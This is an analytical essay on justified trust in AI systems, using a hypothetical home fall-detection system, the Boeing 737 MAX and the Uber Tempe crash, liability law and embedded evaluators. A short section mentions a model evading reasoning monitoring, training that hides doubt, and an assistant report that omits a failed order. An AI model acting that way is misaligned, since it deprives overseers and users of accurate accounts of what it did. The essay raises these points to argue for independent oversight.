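Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems if they share a flaw, as separately written programs often do. For example, two fall detectors trained on the same recordings of young actors might both miss an older woman who slides slowly down a wall.

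In Goldman's original theory, a belief is justified if the process behind it is reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek add that researchers who rely on a test must be able to give reasons for trusting it, but admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Computational reliabilism therefore has its own regress, so the regress objection alone isn't a reason to prefer either view. Reliabilists do seem to have an easier time ending the chain, because much of their evidence doesn't depend on another program. For example, an inspector who lies on the bathroom floor and hears the alarm doesn't need software to interpret the result.

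### Where a good record runs out

Humphreys argued that one sufficiently grave error can undermine a system's reliability even if it barely changes the error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with face-recognition software that had always identified the right suspect until it placed an innocent person at a crime scene. Judged by its error rate alone, the software is as reliable as before, but a court would be right to hesitate before using it again, especially without DNA evidence to catch another mistake.

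Durán tries to save reliabilism by arguing that such errors occur when some evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and by specifying when people should suspend or revise their assessment. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds into a flight. Its navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked, had to store a number too large for the space allotted to it. Nobody had adequately checked that the software suited the new rocket's flight path. Formal verification would have detected the problem.

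This is a good defence of reliabilism for Ariane 5, but the home system's operator can't use it to decide what to do after a single missed fall. A system that misses 1 emergency in 100 is expected to miss some, so one miss doesn't prove that the claimed rate was wrong. The operator needs to know why it happened. If a delivery driver had knocked the sensor off the wall, the record would still be a good guide to other homes. If the software classifies anyone lying under a bath towel as a heap of towels, it will make the same mistake wherever that happens. A record of success can justify switching the system on without an explanation, but the operator often needs one to decide whether to keep it on after a failure.

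Insight can also help inspectors choose which tests to run. Durán describes an image classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to look for snow in the background. It would pass any test in which all the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. An inspector who knew that the classifier relied on snow would test it on a husky in a snowy field, whereas one who knew only its success rate might never think to do so.

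Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, reach a similar compromise. They accept that people can sometimes rely on an opaque system without a full explanation, but think that whoever certifies it still needs a "construction model". This model lists the system's main components and how they interact, the important design choices, and the problems the developers foresee, along with what they have done about them. It needn't reveal every trade secret. Alglave notes that the chip designer Arm publishes a description of how its complex processors can behave without revealing how to build them, and she asks whether AI developers could do something similar for language models.

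Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the reliability of a belief depends partly on the person who forms it. They discuss a robot that helps police search places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map works for solid sources but may miss contamination that isn't in a solid object, so a belief based on the map could be justified for a trained officer but dangerous for an untrained one.

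In the home, the message "No falls detected today" might lead the daughter to believe that her mother hasn't fallen. The message doesn't support that belief if her mother spent the afternoon in the garden. "No falls detected indoors; she was outside from two until four" would show the daughter which hours the system didn't cover. This objection applies less to the automatic ambulance call, because the system acts without anyone having to interpret a message.

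Durán and Pozzi regard transparency as a worthwhile ideal but still favour computational reliabilism. They like that its evidence comes from independent sources and that people actively help produce it. For example, an AI system suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib to treat COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients. The debate improved the advice without anyone inspecting the system's inner workings, as the team behind it became more cautious about recommending the drug for those patients.

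They concede that people rarely have all the relevant evidence, so they may rely too heavily on the few indicators they do have. They call this the "tyranny of the few" and say it is unclear how many indicators would be enough. A family that has seen only a laboratory success rate is in this position. It would be sensible for them to ask for a different kind of evidence, such as results from real homes, before asking for the code.

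### Whether people face the same demand

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold opaque software to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. The reasons people give for a decision often don't match the process that produced it. If a night nurse watched the woman on a monitor and didn't call an ambulance, she might explain that the woman "looked settled". That could be the nurse's actual reason, or an explanation she came up with afterwards for a hunch.

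Some psychological research supports this suspicion. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people are more troubled by opaque algorithms than by opaque judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous than that of AI systems. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and similar across people. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. A biased person will probably be biased in familiar ways, while software may discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard of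 transparency for algorithms than for people in some situations.

Hill's argument fits the home system well. The daughter has a good idea of how nurses fail. They get tired, look away, and sometimes assume that a patient is making a fuss. She wouldn't expect a nurse with a clear view to mistake her mother for a heap of towels. The software's mistakes are harder to anticipate, and 10,000 homes running the same version may all be exposed to the same mistake.

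But a higher standard of transparency doesn't justify refusing a better system. Suppose nurses miss five emergencies in 100 and the software misses one, and good evidence supports both figures for homes like hers. If a home rejected the software because nobody can fully explain it, four more emergencies in every 100 would be missed. It would be more reasonable to hold software to a higher standard where it can easily meet one. For example, software can record every decision with little extra work, while a nurse who had to write down her reasons every minute would have no time to look at the monitor.

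### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation should help people accept a system's good decisions and reject its bad ones. In experiments by Bansal, Kim and their colleagues, explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers, though having sources to check helped.

This kind of explanation can help people make better decisions on average while making them worse at catching mistakes. Suppose that after each minor fall, the home system advises the daughter on whether to call an ambulance, and 80 of every 100 recommendations are right. These figures are invented but follow the pattern in the experiments.

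| What the daughter sees | Right advice accepted, out of 80 | Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A fluent explanation | 72 | 7 | 79 |
| The readings behind the recommendation | 60 | 15 | 75 |

She makes the most correct decisions with the fluent explanation, but only because it leads her to agree more often with a system that is usually right. She would make even more, 80, by accepting all of its advice without reading any explanation. With the readings, she makes fewer correct decisions but catches more than twice as many mistakes. If those mistakes include telling her not to call when her mother has a broken hip, she may be better off with the readings. Developers who test explanations should therefore report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice,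 for the same reason that a track record should separate false alarms from misses.

The best form of explanation also depends on what the reader can check. The daughter can compare "Pulse 118, on the floor for six minutes, didn't answer twice" with what she hears when she phones, but "Our model identified a high-risk pattern" gives her nothing to compare.

### When the system gives its own account

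Language models can explain their decisions in ordinary sentences, which makes them much easier to question than a radar, but their explanations may leave out something important. Hill describes the worry that an AI system could give plausible reasons after the fact while hiding how it really reached a decision. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers check it for misbehaviour. However, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model was better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

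Training could also make the written reasoning less informative. If the developer penalised the home system for writing that it was unsure whether someone had fallen, the system might learn to stop mentioning its doubt while still guessing. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning alone would then think the training had worked far better than it had.

The system's reports to the woman could also have gaps. Suppose it can't reach the pharmacy's website on Monday night, so its order for her medicines fails. On Tuesday it tells her that it has reviewed her medicines and that she has five days' supply left. Both statements are true, but they leave out the failed order, and she won't learn of it until she runs out. A separate record of the failed connection would let the operator detect the omission.

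### A minimum log for the home system

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that a person should define an agent's scope and goals before it starts, and that the environment in which it runs should automatically keep a journal of its activity. An agent that kept its own journal could leave out the same things it leaves out of its reports. For the home system, a simple recorder could copy the sensor readings and the commands sent to the telephone, door and pharmacy, without relying on the main software to describe them.

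Each minute's entry should cover every step of the loop, so that an inspector can tell which one failed.

| What the log records | What an inspector can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The time, the software version and which sensors were working | Whether the system could have detected anything, and whether an update had changed it |
| A summary of the readings | What evidence the software had |
| The estimated probability of an emergency | Whether the software drew the wrong inference |
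| The threshold in force, and who set it | Whether the decision followed the woman's wishes |
| The decision, including "do nothing", and what would have reversed it | Whether the system followed its own rule |
| Any command sent, and whether it worked | Whether the telephone line, lock or pharmacy failed |

Suppose the woman lay on the bathroom floor from 2:14 until morning. If the log entries show a 0.1% probability of an emergency and a threshold of 0.5%, the software misjudged the situation. If they show a probability of 8% and a threshold of 20%, it followed the setting she chose. If they show a call that never connected, the fault was in the telephone line. A log of actions alone would be empty in the first two cases, so they would look the same.

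Recording inaction takes little storage. At one 200-byte entry a minute, a year's log would take up about 105 megabytes, a small fraction of an ordinary memory card. Recording inaction also makes gaps visible. There should be 1,440 entries a day, so if a day has only 1,380, the recorder lost an hour's worth.

Finding a missed fall in the log is harder. If the woman lay undetected for one hour in a year, 60 of the 525,600 entries would be wrong, and a random sample of 1,000 would have only about an 11% chance of including any of them. Inspectors would do better to start with hospital visits, bruises and family reports, and look up the entries for those times. They could also check the minutes when the estimate came closest to the threshold without crossing it, though these might not include a fall in which the software misclassified the woman as towels.

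The log is a serious privacy risk even without the raw radar data. Anyone who read it could learn when the woman sleeps, how often she uses the toilet at night, who visits and when she is out. This information would be useful to a burglar or an insurer. Removing her name would do little to protect her, since the log describes the daily routine of one person at one address.

A reasonable compromise might be to encrypt the log, keep it in her home with the radar readings, and delete both after three months. Monthly totals could be kept longer. If there were an alarm, a complaint or a hospital visit, the recorder would keep the entries from around that time until someone had investigated. Readings that identify visitors or carers should still be deleted within a day unless they are relevant to such an incident. But if a missed fall came to light after four months, the evidence would probably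 be gone.

The woman should be able to read everything in the log and see who else has opened it. Her daughter should see only what her mother has agreed to share, and an inspector should normally need the woman's permission to look at particular dates. But if the system misses a fall and the woman dies, she can't give permission to open that night's entries. So the operator should ask her, when she signs the contract, who may open the log after her death, and the recorder should keep the last weeks of entries until that person has had a chance to read them.

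## Accountability: who answers when the system fails

Even if the log shows that the software mistook the woman for a heap of towels, somebody has to explain the mistake to her daughter, correct it and pay for the harm. Accountability means that an identifiable party is obliged to do these things. Cranefield and Oren describe a three-phase process in which the accountable party reports what it did, answers questions about it, and then faces a judgment and perhaps a penalty.

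An operator that expects to be held accountable after a missed fall has a reason to keep the system from missing falls. This can also give the woman a reason to trust the operator beforehand.

### Penalties as evidence

Nickel thinks users can understand two kinds of evidence without statistics: an independent party's reputation and an effective penalty for failure. The penalty could be punishment, a damaged reputation or lost business, and the user only needs to know that some institution can impose it.

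A penalty's effectiveness depends on how often someone discovers the failure. Suppose the operator could save $1 million a year by fitting a cheaper radar that would cause one more death a year. If each death cost it $5 million in damages, the cheaper radar would lose money. But a missed fall is easy to overlook, and families might find out what happened in only one case in ten. The expected cost would then be $500,000 a year, and the cheaper radar would be profitable. Damages would have to exceed $10 million per discovered death to change that. If families found out in half the cases, anything above $2 million would be enough. A rule that forces the operator to look for missed falls can therefore deter it as much as a much larger penalty.

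Damages for an older woman's death may also be low, because courts often base them on lost earnings. In England, the Fatal Accidents Act doesn't allow an adult child to claim bereavement damages for a parent. The operator of a home system may therefore pay the least in damages for the deaths of the people most likely to live with one.

Losing customers could matter more to the operator than paying damages, but only if customers hear about failures. Voerman and Nickel suggest a public forum where patients can criticise a telecare service and the provider has to respond. They want patients to be able to hold the service to account themselves, or at least to see that others can do it for them.

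Penalties can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Cranefield and Oren cite March and Olsen's finding that people who expect to answer for their actions become more cautious about change and give more attention to irrelevant factors. An operator penalised for missed falls but not for needless ambulance calls has a reason to call an ambulance at the slightest doubt, so it should have to answer for both kinds of error.

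### When vouching is worth something

A patient may trust the home system because her doctor recommends it. Voerman and Nickel set two conditions for this kind of vouching. The patient must already have good reason to trust the doctor, and the doctor's reputation must be at stake if the system fails.

Many doctors would pass the first test but fail the second. If the system missed a fall, the doctor could blame the operator and keep recommending it to other patients. Voerman and Nickel compare such recommendations to counterfeit money, because they make genuine ones less valuable. The woman could ask her doctor, "What will you do if it misses a fall?" A doctor who follows up every fall among patients with the system, and who would warn the others after a bad fall, has put something at stake. That doctor is also more likely to know whether the system works.

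Certificates are meant to support trust in a product without any personal relationship. Voerman and Nickel think a certificate gives patients a good reason for trust only if they can understand it, it is clearly connected to their interests, and a trusted institution effectively backs it. They doubt that the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products that meet European rules, meets these conditions for telecare. Patients may not know what the mark means, and it covers safety but not their other concerns, such as whether the service respects their privacy. An authority could offer a broader certificate, but it is hard to see how its inspectors could check much beyond safety and basic effectiveness.

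This suggests that a narrow certificate is often better than a broad one. An inspector can verify "Detected 95 of 100 staged bathroom falls in an independent test", and the daughter can understand it, though it sounds less comforting than "Trusted Care Product". She would need other evidence about the pharmacy commission.

In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel proposes a less demanding standard for trust in automation. The user must be someone who would accept the reasons that influence the system as relevant to her own interests if she knew them. She must also have some support for expecting the system to do the task adequately. That support can come from experience, from the judgment of people as well informed as she is, or from the designers' commitment to take her interests into account. The designers' commitment seems too weak by itself, because it is evidence of good motives but not of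 ability.

### The responsibility gap

A penalty has to be imposed on someone, but Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nothing prepared the user for that.

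A machine that keeps learning after it is sold can behave in ways its manufacturer couldn't have predicted, because it changes its own settings. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so a more careful programmer couldn't have prevented them all. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that people lack. He thinks society can't give up such machines, so it needs a new way to deal with responsibility to avoid blaming people unjustly.

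The argument is persuasive about individual errors. Perhaps nobody at the company could have known that the software would misread that particular shape on the bathroom floor at 2:14. But the company chose to sell a system that misses 1 emergency in 100 when it could have waited for a better one, so it can be responsible for the miss rate even if it couldn't have predicted each miss. Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because a good average doesn't guarantee against errors. It doesn't, but we also hold people responsible for the risks they impose. A bus company that never services its brakes is to blame for a crash even if it didn't know which bus would crash.

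Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. The law can make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, so victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. The daughter might manage without anyone to resent, but she would still want somebody to have the duty of finding out what happened and preventing it in other homes.

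### Meaningful human control over a missed fall

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to specify how people can remain responsible for machines that act by themselves. They begin with weapons, over which many governments and campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it in detail. Their account sets two necessary conditions for the whole arrangement of people and machines, but doesn't require anyone to approve each action.

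The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and moral reasons of the people behind it. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A home system that tracks whether a woman has fallen would detect a fall if she had fallen and would not report one if she hadn't, across a wide range of circumstances. It would also behave differently if the relevant reasons changed, for example if she decided she didn't want an ambulance after minor falls.

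The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink.

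Suppose the home system doesn't call an ambulance because it has classified the woman as a heap of towels. Tracking has failed because the software didn't respond to the fact that mattered. Now suppose it correctly judged her chance of needing help, but didn't call because that chance was below the threshold she chose. The result could be just as bad for her, but the system would have tracked both the evidence and her wishes.

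Tracing can fail in the towel case too. Suppose an engineer knows the radar confuses people with towels but assumes the night desk will catch such mistakes. The night manager knows she will have to answer for missed falls but believes the radar can recognise anyone. Each meets half of the condition, and nobody meets all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between programmers and military commanders, and count it as a responsibility gap.

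This gap comes from how the company divided the work, so the company can close it. It could put one manager in charge of each release, show her the failed tests, and tell her that she will answer for the result. She wouldn't need to understand every calculation in the software, only what it can do, where it fails and what the consequences may be. She could therefore meet the condition even for many learning systems, though she would need new test results whenever further learning might have changed what the system can do.

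The tracing condition should probably also require the authority to delay the release. As written, a manager without that authority would meet the condition if she understood the danger and expected the blame. She would be a convenient scapegoat but would give the woman at home little protection.

Users also have some responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, and that its designers must make this check possible. If they don't, the designers may be responsible for an accident.

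Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A home system that sends every order to the pharmacy that pays the highest commission could be under firm human control, with a manager who understands exactly what it does. The woman would still be overcharged, even though someone would be responsible for it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX contained a continuous system that almost none of its pilots knew about before the first crash. Its engines were heavier than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which could sometimes push the nose too high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. When a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

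On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both crashes, according to Good Morning America, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports on an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, so it isn't neutral, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Together with other accounts, it shows a failure at each stage.

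| Stage | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Design | MCAS relied on one sensor, although every 737 MAX had two | Tracking, because the software responded to a broken sensor and not to the aircraft's real position |
| Approval at Boeing | The chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it | Tracing, because the person answerable for the design didn't understand its effects |
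| Testing | Boeing didn't tell the regulator that a test pilot had taken 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | Reporting, because the regulator couldn't ask about a result it had never seen |
| Pilots' manuals | The manuals didn't mention MCAS | The pilots' ability to check the system they were relying on |
| Certification | The regulator delegated much of the oversight to Boeing | Independent vouching |
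| After the first crash | The aircraft stayed in service until a second one crashed | Preventing a repeat |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, approved Boeing's 737 MAX. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight among the five main factors in the committee's report. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's majority accused the FAA of delegating much of its oversight to Boeing. Passengers who saw the FAA's approval as an independent check were therefore relying partly on Boeing's opinion of its own aircraft.

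Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. But according to a fact sheet from the committee, MCAS's reliance on one sensor violated an FAA requirement. If so, better rules wouldn't have been enough, because someone also had to enforce the existing ones. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required MCAS to read both sensors, according to World of Aviation.

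Because MCAS didn't learn, Boeing could have worked out in advance what it would do with a false reading. The unpredictability that worried Matthias therefore can't explain why responsibility is hard to assign here. A better explanation is that many people each knew or controlled part of the problem. Nickel describes a similar spread of blame in engineering generally. After a bridge collapsed near Quebec in 1907, people mostly blamed one consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper. After recent failures such as the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the Genoa bridge collapse, people have also blamed companies and government bodies. Nickel attributes this change partly to governments taking responsibility for technological risks and then handing some oversight back to companies.

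The case also poses a problem for Nickel's two kinds of evidence, because a passenger boarding a 737 MAX in October 2018 had both. Boeing stood to lose a fortune if its aircraft crashed, and a regulator had staked its reputation on their safety. These are usually good signs in aviation, so the passenger's trust was probably justified, but it was misplaced. Large penalties can't make a company act on a danger that its decision-makers don't understand. Penalties may also seem remote to managers facing a deadline, and the committee found that Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo.

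### Who has paid for the crashes

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The total included about $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for a fund for the victims' families, and a criminal fine of about $244 million. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, but then asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge dismissed it in November 2025, although he disagreed with the request (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

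Civil cases have continued. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports a 2026 verdict for the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight. It was the third trial over damages from that crash, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*. An appeals court reversed a decision that let investors who accuse Boeing of concealing safety problems sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

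Boeing may not bear the whole cost. Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row* describes an arbitration over insurance cover for the Ethiopian crash. If an insurer pays the damages, they penalize Boeing only through its premiums and any losses the policy excludes.

The legal process has produced a good deal of compensation but very little individual blame, and the $29 million verdict came more than seven years after the crash. The home system's operator would probably face less pressure, because an air crash kills many people at once and brings investigators from several countries, while missed falls would kill one person at a time in different homes.

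### Rules for the next failure

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override them and stop them. A home system that counts as a medical device and needs outside approval would probably be high-risk. But nobody could review every decision it makes, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that involving a person doesn't guarantee effective control over a system that works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Overseers will instead have to choose the settings, investigate doubtful cases and be able to switch the system off.

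The Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems to monitor how the systems perform after sale and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Makers of medical devices already face similar deadlines. A company that never hears about a fall its home system missed has nothing to report, so the duty to monitor matters more than the deadline.

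EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Since August 2, 2026, however, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models (such as those that run AI assistants), restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

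The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defects even if they weren't careless. That includes defects introduced by updates they control, such as the update that disabled the bathroom radar. If the daughter has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into their own laws.

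That would help her a great deal, because she couldn't examine the radar's software herself. But she may still lose. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, which is close to Nickel's idea that a user is entitled to a device's performance. If the operator clearly warned that the system misses 1 emergency in 100, a court might decide that a single miss wasn't a defect. A court could much more easily find a defect if the system missed everyone who fell under a towel.

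Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility more directly, though only for vehicles. Before a self-driving car can use the roads under the Act, a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding, but must take over when the car issues a valid request. Companies commit a crime if they give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they have a duty to provide. The cars must be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

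Naming the responsible company in advance avoids much of Matthias's problem, because nobody has to show after a crash that the company could have predicted it. A similar rule for home systems could require one company to answer for failures in the radar, the software, the telephone connection and the night desk. The daughter would then deal with only that company, and the companies could settle reimbursement among themselves.

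### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators much closer access to their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

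This is nearly the reverse of the arrangement at Boeing, where the regulator relied on the company for much of the checking. Here, people from outside organisations work inside the company. An evaluator with this access might discover that an engineer's warning never reached the person who approved a release, which tests of the finished product would be unlikely to reveal.

The evaluators have less power and independence than bank examiners, though. Bank examiners work for an authority that can penalise the bank, whereas the evaluators have access because the companies agreed to give it. They can publish criticism, which may damage a company's reputation, but they can't order the company to withdraw a model. An evaluator that wants to keep its access may also hesitate to write a harsh report, even if nobody asks it to soften anything.

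By Voerman and Nickel's tests, the evaluators have reputations to lose, and people who follow AI research may have good reason to trust them. But a user can rely on them only if they make a specific claim about a model, and only if that claim concerns something the user depends on. A report that a model didn't sabotage its developer's safety tests would be valuable to the public, but the woman would learn very little from it about whether an assistant built on that model will pay the right pharmacy bill.

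### Compensation for harm that nobody can undo

If the system misses a fall and the woman dies, no payment can undo her death. Compensation can therefore support her trust only by influencing what the operator does before she falls.

That support is fairly weak. It depends on someone discovering the missed fall, damages large enough to matter, an operator that can pay them, and engineers who know how to prevent the next miss. Insurance weakens the support further by moving the cost away from the operator. An insurer could also strengthen it, because the insurer has its own money at stake and sees claims from many homes. If it charged more for systems that missed more falls, a low premium would be evidence that a system missed few. But a low premium could also mean that courts award little for the deaths of older people, so the woman would need to know how the insurer had calculated it.

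Compensation can make a risk reasonable to accept without making the system more trustworthy. Suppose the woman supports a disabled son, and a large payment would provide for him after her death. She might choose the home system over a slightly safer one whose maker has no insurance. The payment would give her a good reason to rely on the system, but no more confidence that it would detect her fall.

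The remedy that helps her most is preventing repeated failures. After she dies, it can only help other people, but she benefits now from every earlier miss that the operator investigated and fixed. Before she lets the system decide when to call an ambulance, she should ask what happened after it last missed a fall in someone else's home. A good answer would include the cause, the fix, the test that showed the fix worked, and who approved it.

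## Checking, correcting and withdrawing trust over time

Suppose the operator explains the home system's last missed fall well, and the woman lets the system call an ambulance by itself. Her evidence for trusting it then starts to go out of date as the developer sends out updates, the wristband's battery weakens, and she becomes frailer. Her trust stays justified only if someone keeps collecting evidence, but trust also seems to require that she stop checking. Trusting a system means giving it discretion, on Nickel's later account, or no longer questioning it, on Nguyen's. She would be taking that discretion back if she approved every decision, but if nobody ever checked the system, she would go on trusting it even after its radar failed.

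### Checking a sample, and letting others check

This conflict is less serious than it looks, because people can check a decision after it takes effect. Unlike requiring approval beforehand, a later check leaves control of the decision with whoever made it. For example, a shop owner who goes through the accounts every spring still leaves the bookkeeper free to run them all year.

The family doesn't need to check much, either. Staging a fall on the bathroom floor once a month takes the daughter two minutes and leaves about 43,000 decisions unexamined. How often she should do it depends on how long a dead radar could go unnoticed. If the radar can fail at any time, a monthly test will find the fault after about 15 days on average. With two emergencies a year, the chance of one happening before the test finds the fault is about 8%. With a yearly test, the chance is 57%. The system could also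 check daily that the radar is sending a signal, which would find a dead radar within a day. But that check wouldn't detect software that mistakes people for towels, so the family needs the staged falls too.

Other people can do much of the checking. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three ways to oversee an AI agent. People can steer it by setting its task and permissions in advance, monitor it while it works, or audit its actions afterwards. Each is necessary but has limits. In the home, the woman steers the system when she chooses a threshold, but she can't foresee every kind of night. An inspector who audits the log may find a missed fall months too late to help her. Staff at the operator's night desk can monitor the system in real time, but they may miss a fall too, because people are bad at watching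 machines that rarely fail.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Taking over also requires skills that people lose without practice, and they need those skills when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

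Suppose a nurse on the night desk watches 100 homes for 200 eight-hour shifts a year. About 37 emergencies will occur during those shifts. If the system misses 1 in 100 of them, the nurse will have to notice a missed emergency about once every three years.

In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They detected far fewer failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did it well.

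Missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was careless, though. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a person with several things to watch should look only occasionally at the most reliable one, and will therefore miss some of its failures even with an ideal strategy. This seems right, and it means that better discipline can't prevent every missed failure. Occasional checks are a sensible way to find out whether a machine still works, but they can't be relied on to catch a failure that kills within seconds.

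### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data and cabin video to reconstruct the timeline of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

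| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, but the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and discards her earlier positions at each switch | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
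| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Takes the steering wheel |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators routinely saw people do this. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, but the car did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. That left the operator as the main safeguard, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

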